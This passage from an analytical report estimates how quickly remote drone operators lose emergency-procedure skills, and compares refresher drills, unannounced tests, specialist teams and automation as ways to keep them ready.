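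The instructors also noticed that the most overconfident trainees were often those who had flown recently and frequently. These trainees rushed and sometimes skipped steps. When they had to explain what each step was for, their understanding often proved shallow or wrong. With five people this is only anecdotal, but it fits the evidence that airline and private pilots are poor judges of their own skill loss. Regular flying may make operators feel ready for emergencies without giving them much emergency practice.

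Few other studies follow remote operators over time. Torrence, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Annotated Bibliography (1990–2019)*, collected 88 works on the knowledge, skills and testing of drone pilots for the FAA and noted that few looked at long-term performance. However, they didn't search for "retention" or "skill decay", so they could have missed relevant studies. One work they describe tracked military drone pilots' performance ratings for three years. Mental aptitude tests predicted the ratings in the first year but not across all three, while some personality traits did predict them. Ratings of everyday work can't show whether a pilot could still handle an emergency, so this isn't a retention test either.

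### Remote drivers and robot supervisors

Remote driving provides better data, though on learning rather than forgetting. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied 25 people learning to drive cars around Las Vegas from a control room. Each car had a safety driver on board. Over 14,292 kilometres, the safety drivers took over 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, such as braking too late for a sign.

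Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 kilometres, or about 19 hours of driving at these drivers' speeds, and then levelled off. The drivers were practising the same skills at every junction, whereas a drone operator could supervise flights for 19 hours without once having to deal with a lost link. The result therefore doesn't show that around 20 hours is enough for a drone operator to become reliable.

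Part of the improvement may also come from changes in who was driving. Hans and Adamy's *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), which uses the same data, shows that all 25 people contributed to the first 200 kilometres, but only 18 to the next stage and 16 to the last. If the weaker drivers stopped early, the average would improve even if nobody learned anything. That seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it makes the curve a less certain measure of how fast one person learns. Neither paper tests drivers after a planned break, so the curve can't show how fast the skill would fade.

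Supervising a robot resembles supervising a drone more than driving a car does. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels and could intervene once per run. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. The novices intervened earlier, often as soon as the robot stalled or came close to a wall. The others gave it more time to recover and intervened closer to the point where it was actually stuck.

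So part of expertise may be knowing when to leave the automation alone. An operator who loses this skill could interfere with an aircraft that is already flying itself home safely. But waiting too long can also be dangerous, as when the pilot of the RQ-4B cut the control link too late. The right timing depends on the emergency, so a general habit of acting quickly or of waiting is not enough.

Jiang and colleagues compared people with different backgrounds, not the same people before and after a break, so we don't know whether an expert who stops practising goes back to behaving like a novice. The difference between the groups is also less certain than the published statistics suggest, because the analysis treats each person's four runs as if they came from four different people. The robot got stuck in every run, so the conditions were very different from a shift in which the operator expects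 nothing to happen.

### How often contingencies happen

How long an operator goes without practice depends on how often she has to intervene. The NASA paper gives no rate for these interventions. The FAA has a standard form, *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Flight Anomaly Reports*, for operators in two of its drone programmes to report individual problems. Researchers could calculate a rate from reports like these only if they also knew the number of hours flown and operators reported minor problems as reliably as crashes.

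In the remote-driving data, the 183 interventions happened in about 648 hours of driving, which works out to roughly one every three and a half hours. Hans and Adamy counted only mistakes by the remote driver and left out technical failures, so this isn't a contingency rate. The figure also averages beginners with people who had driven several hundred kilometres. Applying it to a drone that flies its own route would be badly misleading.

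Even an accurate contingency rate can make operators look better practised than they are. The crew at Kanoya had seen link faults daily, but those faults may not have required the response that the crash did. A monthly total of "lost links" could consist mostly of faults that cleared up before anyone had to act.

How often each operator has to carry out a particular procedure is more useful for estimating readiness than a fleet-wide total. A company with 50 operators and 50 navigation failures a year averages one per operator, but some operators will go the whole year without seeing one. To show how often each operator performs a procedure, the company's logs would need to record who was on duty, whether the aircraft recovered by itself, and what the operator did.

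## Estimating a remote operator's readiness between rare emergencies

Without such logs, we can only estimate an operator's readiness by combining an assumed rate of emergencies with retention data from other jobs. Below, we estimate how often an operator meets a given emergency, how much skill she loses between practices, and how likely she is to pass a test after that loss. We then add regular refreshers to the estimate. Only one of the inputs comes from measurements.

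| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft supervised at once | 10 | Assumed |
| Hours on duty a year | 1,500 | Assumed |
| Rate of one kind of emergency | 1 per 100,000 aircraft-hours | Assumed |
| Loss of skill | Tatel's lines for accuracy | Measured, mostly in other jobs |
| Pass rate at the end of training | 95% | Assumed |
| Test scores | Normally distributed, with a constant spread | Assumed |
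| Effect of a refresher | Restores the pass rate to 95% | Assumed |

### How often an operator meets each emergency

events per year = aircraft supervised × hours per year × events per aircraft-hour

These inputs give 10 × 1,500 / 100,000 = 0.15 events a year, or one every 6.7 years on average. If events happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−0.15), or 86%.

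| Aircraft supervised | Events of one kind per year | Operators who see none in a year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 99% | 67 years |
| 5 | 0.075 | 93% | 13 years |
| 10 | 0.15 | 86% | 6.7 years |
| 20 | 0.30 | 74% | 3.3 years |
| 50 | 0.75 | 47% | 16 months |

Supervising more aircraft gives an operator more experience of emergencies, but she would need about 133 aircraft to meet each kind twice a year. She would also do less flying herself. Aerospace America reports that operators in NASA simulations said they couldn't monitor several aircraft at once, and that they would have to leave more routine work to automation to stay free for emergencies.

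If each of the nine contingencies in the earlier table happened at this rate, an operator with ten aircraft would face an average of 1.35 emergencies a year, and 26% of operators would face none in a given year. Most operators would therefore have some recent experience of emergencies, but would still go years without a navigation failure or a lost link.

The calculations also count each aircraft's failure as a separate event. If a mobile network failure cut off all ten aircraft at once, it would count as ten events but give the operator only one chance to practise recognising it. If every lost link were part of such a failure, she would face one about every 67 years.

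#### What published rates suggest

The assumed rate matches the design target in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), which sets a limit of one lost control link per 100,000 hours for drones on search and rescue missions. Real links may fail more often than this target.

Short interruptions seem to be more common. Skyward (2022), a drone company, logged 274 flights totalling 165 hours and had a full control link 98.22% of the time, which leaves an average of about 39 seconds per flight without one. The figure doesn't show how long each gap lasted or whether the aircraft lost contact completely. An operator could see brief dropouts on most flights and a real lost link only once in several years, and she might learn from this that the link always comes back if she waits.

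The drone maker Skydio reports one technical malfunction per 5,124 customer flights of its X10 drone between April and June 2026 (*Reliability dashboard*, 2026). Most respondents to an FAA survey expected delivery flights to last no more than 30 minutes. If each X10 flight lasted 30 minutes, ten aircraft each flying 1,500 hours a year would make 30,000 flights and have about six malfunctions, roughly 40 times the assumed rate. This is a rough conversion, because Skydio's customers may fly for other purposes and for different lengths of time.

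Those six malfunctions would include many kinds of fault. The most common would be a failure to avoid an obstacle, which may leave the operator no time to act. A fault that made up one in twenty malfunctions would occur about 0.3 times a year per operator, and three-quarters of operators would see none in a given year. However, the incidents that Skydio describes are mostly crashes and damage, so its count may leave out faults that an operator handled well.

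The rate is also falling. Skydio reports that the number of flights between incidents of all kinds rose by more than 150% in a year. An operator who supervised the same number of flights would therefore meet less than 40% as many incidents as the year before, and get less practice at handling them.

### From lost skill to a pass rate

At 0.15 events a year, 26% of operators would meet a given emergency within two years of training. The other 74% would first meet it later, beyond the period Tatel's data cover. Without refreshers, we therefore can't use those data to estimate how ready most operators would be when they first need the procedure.

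Within those two years, we can turn the predicted loss of skill into a pass rate:

pass rate = Φ(1.645 − loss)

The function Φ(z), where Φ is the Greek letter phi, gives the share of a normal, bell-shaped distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above the average. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%. Φ(1.645) is 95%, so if 95% of operators pass at the end of training, the average score of all operators must be 1.645 standard deviations above the pass mark.

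Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the standard deviation is 10, so the average at the end of training is about 86.5. The pooled accuracy line predicts a loss of 1.18 standard deviations after a year, lowering the average to about 74.7. That is 0.465 standard deviations above the pass mark, which gives an operator a 68% chance of passing (Φ(0.465)).

| Months without practice | Loss, all tasks | Pass rate | Loss, real-world tasks | Pass rate |
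|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 88% | 0.48 | 88% |
| 6 | 0.72 | 82% | 0.63 | 84% |
| 12 | 1.18 | 68% | 0.93 | 76% |
| 24 | 2.12 | 32% | 1.53 | 55% |

The choice of line makes little difference in the first six months but a large difference after two years. On the all-tasks line, operators lose less skill in the second year than in the first (0.94 standard deviations against 1.18), yet the pass rate falls further (36 percentage points against 27). This is because scores cluster around the average, which by then is close to the pass mark, so the same loss of skill puts more operators below it.

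These pass rates illustrate what the average loss would mean, but tasks differ too much for them to serve as a forecast for any particular procedure. The range given earlier for true results at six months corresponds to pass rates from 36% to 99%, so the 82% in the table could be much too high or much too low for a given procedure.

### What regular practice would do

The table below assumes that every refresher restores the pass rate to 95%, and that the rate then falls along the all-tasks line until the next session. An arrow marks a practice session.

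| Practice | Month 0 | Month 3 | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 95% | 88 → 95% | 88 → 95% | 88 → 95% | 88 → 95% |
| Every 6 months | 95% | 88% | 82 → 95% | 88% | 82 → 95% |
| Every 12 months | 95% | 88% | 82% | 76% | 68 → 95% |

Real emergencies come at random times, so how many an organisation handles well over the years depends on the average height of the sawtooth. The lowest point determines what minimum standard the organisation can promise for every day of the year.

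| Practice | Average, all tasks | Lowest, all tasks | Average, real-world tasks | Lowest, real-world tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 3 months | 90% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| Every 6 months | 88% | 82% | 88% | 84% |
| Every 12 months | 81% | 68% | 84% | 76% |
| Every 24 months | 66% | 32% | 75% | 55% |

A company with 50 such operators would face 7.5 emergencies of a given kind each year. On the all-tasks line, its operators would mishandle about 1.4 of them with yearly practice, 0.9 with practice every six months and 0.8 with practice every three months. Moving from yearly to six-monthly practice takes 50 more sessions a year, or about 110 for each mishandled emergency avoided. Moving from six-monthly to three-monthly practice takes about 560 more sessions for each one avoided.

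This estimate probably understates the benefit of very frequent practice, which it makes look hardly worth the effort. It treats the line's intercept, a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation, as immediate, but monthly practice might prevent some of that loss. In the CPR trial described earlier, 58% of those who practised monthly reached the excellent standard, compared with 26% of those who practised quarterly. This estimate puts the two schedules only about one percentage point apart.

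The sawtooth also leaves out the effect of repeated practice on later forgetting. The surgical residents who relearned their knots seemed to forget less the second time, so an operator's readiness may fall less after a refresher than it did after her first training. But a refresher may not bring everyone back to 95%, especially if it is short or ends before the weaker operators have caught up.

An organisation has to count the interval separately for each procedure. If operators attend a session every three months but each session covers only three of the nine contingencies, they practise each contingency once every nine months. Their lowest pass rate would then be 76%, not 88%.

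### How existing practice rules compare

The US requires airline pilots to make three take-offs and landings every 90 days. This rule would correspond to a pass rate of about 88% for the skills it covers, which don't include emergency procedures.

Nuclear power has a closer equivalent, because US reactor operators must practise rare events as well as work regular shifts. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, they have to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who works fewer must do 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Separately, the rules list 27 operations and faults to practise, on a simulator if necessary:

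| How often | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 12 | Start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant, loss of electrical power |
| Every two years | 15 | Reactor trip, steam line break, control rods that won't move |

Operators also take an operating test every year, and those who do poorly can be sent for faster retraining. The test covers only a sample of the required skills, so an operator could pass without showing that they can handle a particular fault.

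If reactor operators forgot at the rate of the all-tasks line, then just before their next practice only 68% would pass on events practised every year, and 32% on those practised every two years. That is probably too pessimistic, because they train for much longer than most people in Tatel's data and one simulated accident can exercise several of the listed skills. The rules also let a plant replace the fixed list with its own programme if the regulator approves it. The rules therefore show what one industry considers a reasonable minimum, but not that a yearly interval is safe.

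Under these rules, senior reactor operators get credit for directing an exercise while somebody else works the controls. This makes sense if directing is their job in an emergency, but a remote operator who works alone would need to do the steps herself. The definition of "every year" would also matter in adapting the rules for drones, because if a company counted by calendar year, an operator could practise in January and then not until December of the following year, a gap of 23 months.

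The United States doesn't yet have a final rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under review on December 3, four days before the legal deadline. Under the proposed version, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would sometimes have to give way to drones. Their pilots may not see a small drone in time, so a remote operator might still have to act.

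### Where the estimate could be wrong

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most. Each row below starts from the all-tasks line, unless it says otherwise.

| Assumption | Pass rate at 6 months | Pass rate at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 82% | 68% |
| Only 80% pass at the end of training | 55% | 37% |
| 99% pass at the end of training | 95% | 87% |
| Scores become 1.5 times as spread out | 73% | 62% |
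| Loss is 1.5 times as large | 71% | 45% |
| Skill declines as on the military and transportation line | 92% | 92% |

The standard people reach in training has an especially large effect on how many can still pass a year later. For the same loss of skill, 37% pass after a year if 80% could pass at the start, compared with 87% if 99% could. This strengthens the case for overlearning.

#### Professionals may forget more slowly

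The slope of the military and transportation line is very uncertain. If the line is flat, as estimated, 92% of remote operators would still pass after a year, but at its steepest plausible slope only about 63% would. The results of the Honeywell study also make experience alone a weak reason to expect operators to remember a procedure they haven't used.

#### Thinking tasks may fade faster

The 1998 meta-analysis found that the average loss was about 1.5 times as large for cognitive tasks as for physical ones. Tatel's line covers hands-on tasks, and applying that ratio to it lowers the pass rate after a year to 45%. The ratio is a rough guide at best, but the result shows that a fairly small change in the rate of loss could leave fewer than half the operators ready.

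#### Checklists help and surprise hurts

The pass rates so far are for an announced test from memory, but in a real emergency operators must also recognise the problem in time. If 70% do so, as in the earlier invented example, and 68% of those can complete the procedure after a year, about 48% succeed. Raising recognition to 90% would increase this to about 61%, and also adding a checklist that raised completion to 95% would increase it to about 86%.

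#### Measured pass rates are often lower

Few studies report the share of people who still meet a standard, but several that do found much lower shares than this estimate. Among the Navy corpsmen, 32% still met the standard after six months and 14% after 12. Among the surgical residents, 45% met it on the easier knot and 14% on the harder one after six to eight months. Tatel also cites a study by de Ruijter and colleagues in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification, compared with the 32% this estimate would give.

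These people may have forgotten unusually fast, or they may have finished training with less margin above the passing standard. Someone who stops training after passing once might fail the same test the next day. If the corpsmen lost skill at the all-tasks rate, their six-month result implies that only about 60% could have passed a fresh test on the day training ended. From that starting point, the same rate predicts an 18% pass rate after 12 months, close to the 14% measured. The groups were small, so the match could be luck.

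An employer could check this estimate cheaply by testing operators again a few days after they qualify. If the pass rate on the second test is closer to 60% than 95%, the estimate is far too optimistic for those operators, and longer initial training may help more than earlier refreshers.

### Choosing between drills, surprise tests, specialists and automation

Simulator drills are the most direct remedy, because the employer decides how often each procedure comes up. They also give far more practice than real events. An operator who practises a procedure twice a year in the simulator and needs it in a real emergency an average of 0.15 times a year gets 93% of her practice from drills. But in a drill she usually knows something is about to go wrong, so she may become fluent in the steps without getting better at recognising when to start them.

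#### Unannounced tests

Unannounced tests also require operators to recognise the fault, and an employer can estimate how many do so by running announced tests as well. Suppose a company randomly assigns each operator to one kind of test. If 80% pass when they know the fault is coming and 56% pass when they don't, then roughly 56 / 80, or 70%, of those given the unannounced test recognised the fault in time.

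Surprise tests need a simulator session that is mostly uneventful, or the operator will expect the fault. A four-hour session with one hidden fault gives her one attempt, whereas ten-minute drills could give her more than 20 in the same time. It makes sense to use drills for most of the practice and surprise tests to check whether the practice is working.

One test is also weak evidence of one operator's readiness, because somebody with a 68% chance of success would pass about two times in three. Results for a whole company are more useful. If 50 operators each take one test and 68% pass, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. With ten operators it is about 29 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good training programme from a poor one. Most organisations in the FAA survey had ten or fewer drone pilots, so they would have to pool results over several years or with other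 companies.

#### A specialist team

A large company could send every emergency to a few specialists, who would get much more real practice. Covering one post around the clock takes about six people, each working 1,500 hours a year. A company with 50 operators would have 7.5 emergencies of one kind a year, so each of six specialists would handle 1.25, about eight times as many as if all 50 operators shared them. In a given year, 29% of the specialists would still see none, so they would still need drills. A company with only ten operators would have 1.5 emergencies of each kind a year, too few to keep even one specialist in practice for most of the year.

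The main difficulty is the handover. Wolter and Davikoff's *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations* describes a NASA study in which 13 pilots, controllers and a dispatcher discussed how remote pilots might share large cargo aircraft. The pilots mostly preferred to keep the aircraft with the problem and hand over the healthy ones, because a newcomer would need longer to understand an abnormal flight. They made an exception for busy airspace, where it might be safer to keep a healthy aircraft on approach and hand over an abnormal one cruising elsewhere. The group gave little support to dedicated standby pilots, which it considered an inefficient use of staff.

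The participants gave opinions about imagined situations, and nobody tested whether the handovers would work. They were also concerned with workload and efficiency, so they may have given little weight to how much practice each pilot would get. Under their preferred solution, each operator would still handle her own rare emergencies, which a specialist team is meant to avoid. In a NASA white paper on supervising several aircraft at once, Lacher makes no recommendation, and the group behind it wants more research and testing first.

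As a compromise, the operator could keep control of the aircraft while a specialist joins her to troubleshoot and talk to air traffic control. Participants in the NASA study also suggested sharing tasks, though they didn't discuss it in depth. The specialist would gain experience from every case, and the operator wouldn't have to explain the whole flight before anyone could act. But this works only when there are minutes to spare. The operator would still have to recognise the problem and take the first action, so a specialist team can't replace her own practice.

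#### Removing the human step

An operator can't forget a step that the aircraft does automatically. According to Zipline's *What is happening when a pod or drone lands by parachute*, its delivery drones run hundreds of safety checks every second. If a check fails, the drone abandons the delivery and flies to the nearest dock, or releases a parachute if that is safer. DroneXL, a trade publication, lists only two parachute landings alongside a company figure of 2.5 million deliveries. The list may be incomplete and doesn't show how often a drone should have released a parachute but didn't.

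Automation is most attractive when the correct action is simple, urgent and the same every time. At Kanoya, the crew had seconds to match a throttle lever to the engine's power. After a lost link, software could instead ignore the lever until the pilot confirmed its setting, which would give her time to notice the mismatch.

The usual objection to automation is that it leaves people worse prepared for the cases it can't handle. Gan and Gan illustrate this with an invented organisation that uses an automated checker to find errors. With the weakest checker, the organisation finds 86.8% of errors while the checker works, and its staff find 75.0% when it first fails. With the best checker, those figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. The second figure is lower because the organisation no longer sees any reason to pay for routine practice.

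Even so, the better checker finds more errors overall unless it is unavailable more than about 19% of the time, assuming that staff never recover their skill during an outage. The same reasoning applies to a lost link. If automation handled 95% of cases correctly and an operator could rescue 60% of the rest, 98% would end well. If lack of practice cut her success rate to 30%, the total would fall only to 96.5%, still far better than she could do alone. An organisation that cares mainly about the total should therefore automate the step, provided that the automation is that reliable and its failures are no more dangerous than hers.

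A regulator might care more about the remaining failures, particularly if one of them could bring an aircraft down on people. Operators would also have practised these emergencies least. If automation took over 99% of them, an operator would face one of a given kind about once every 670 years, and a company with 50 operators about once every 13 years. A specialist team would not help with events that rare, so the company would have to rely on drills.
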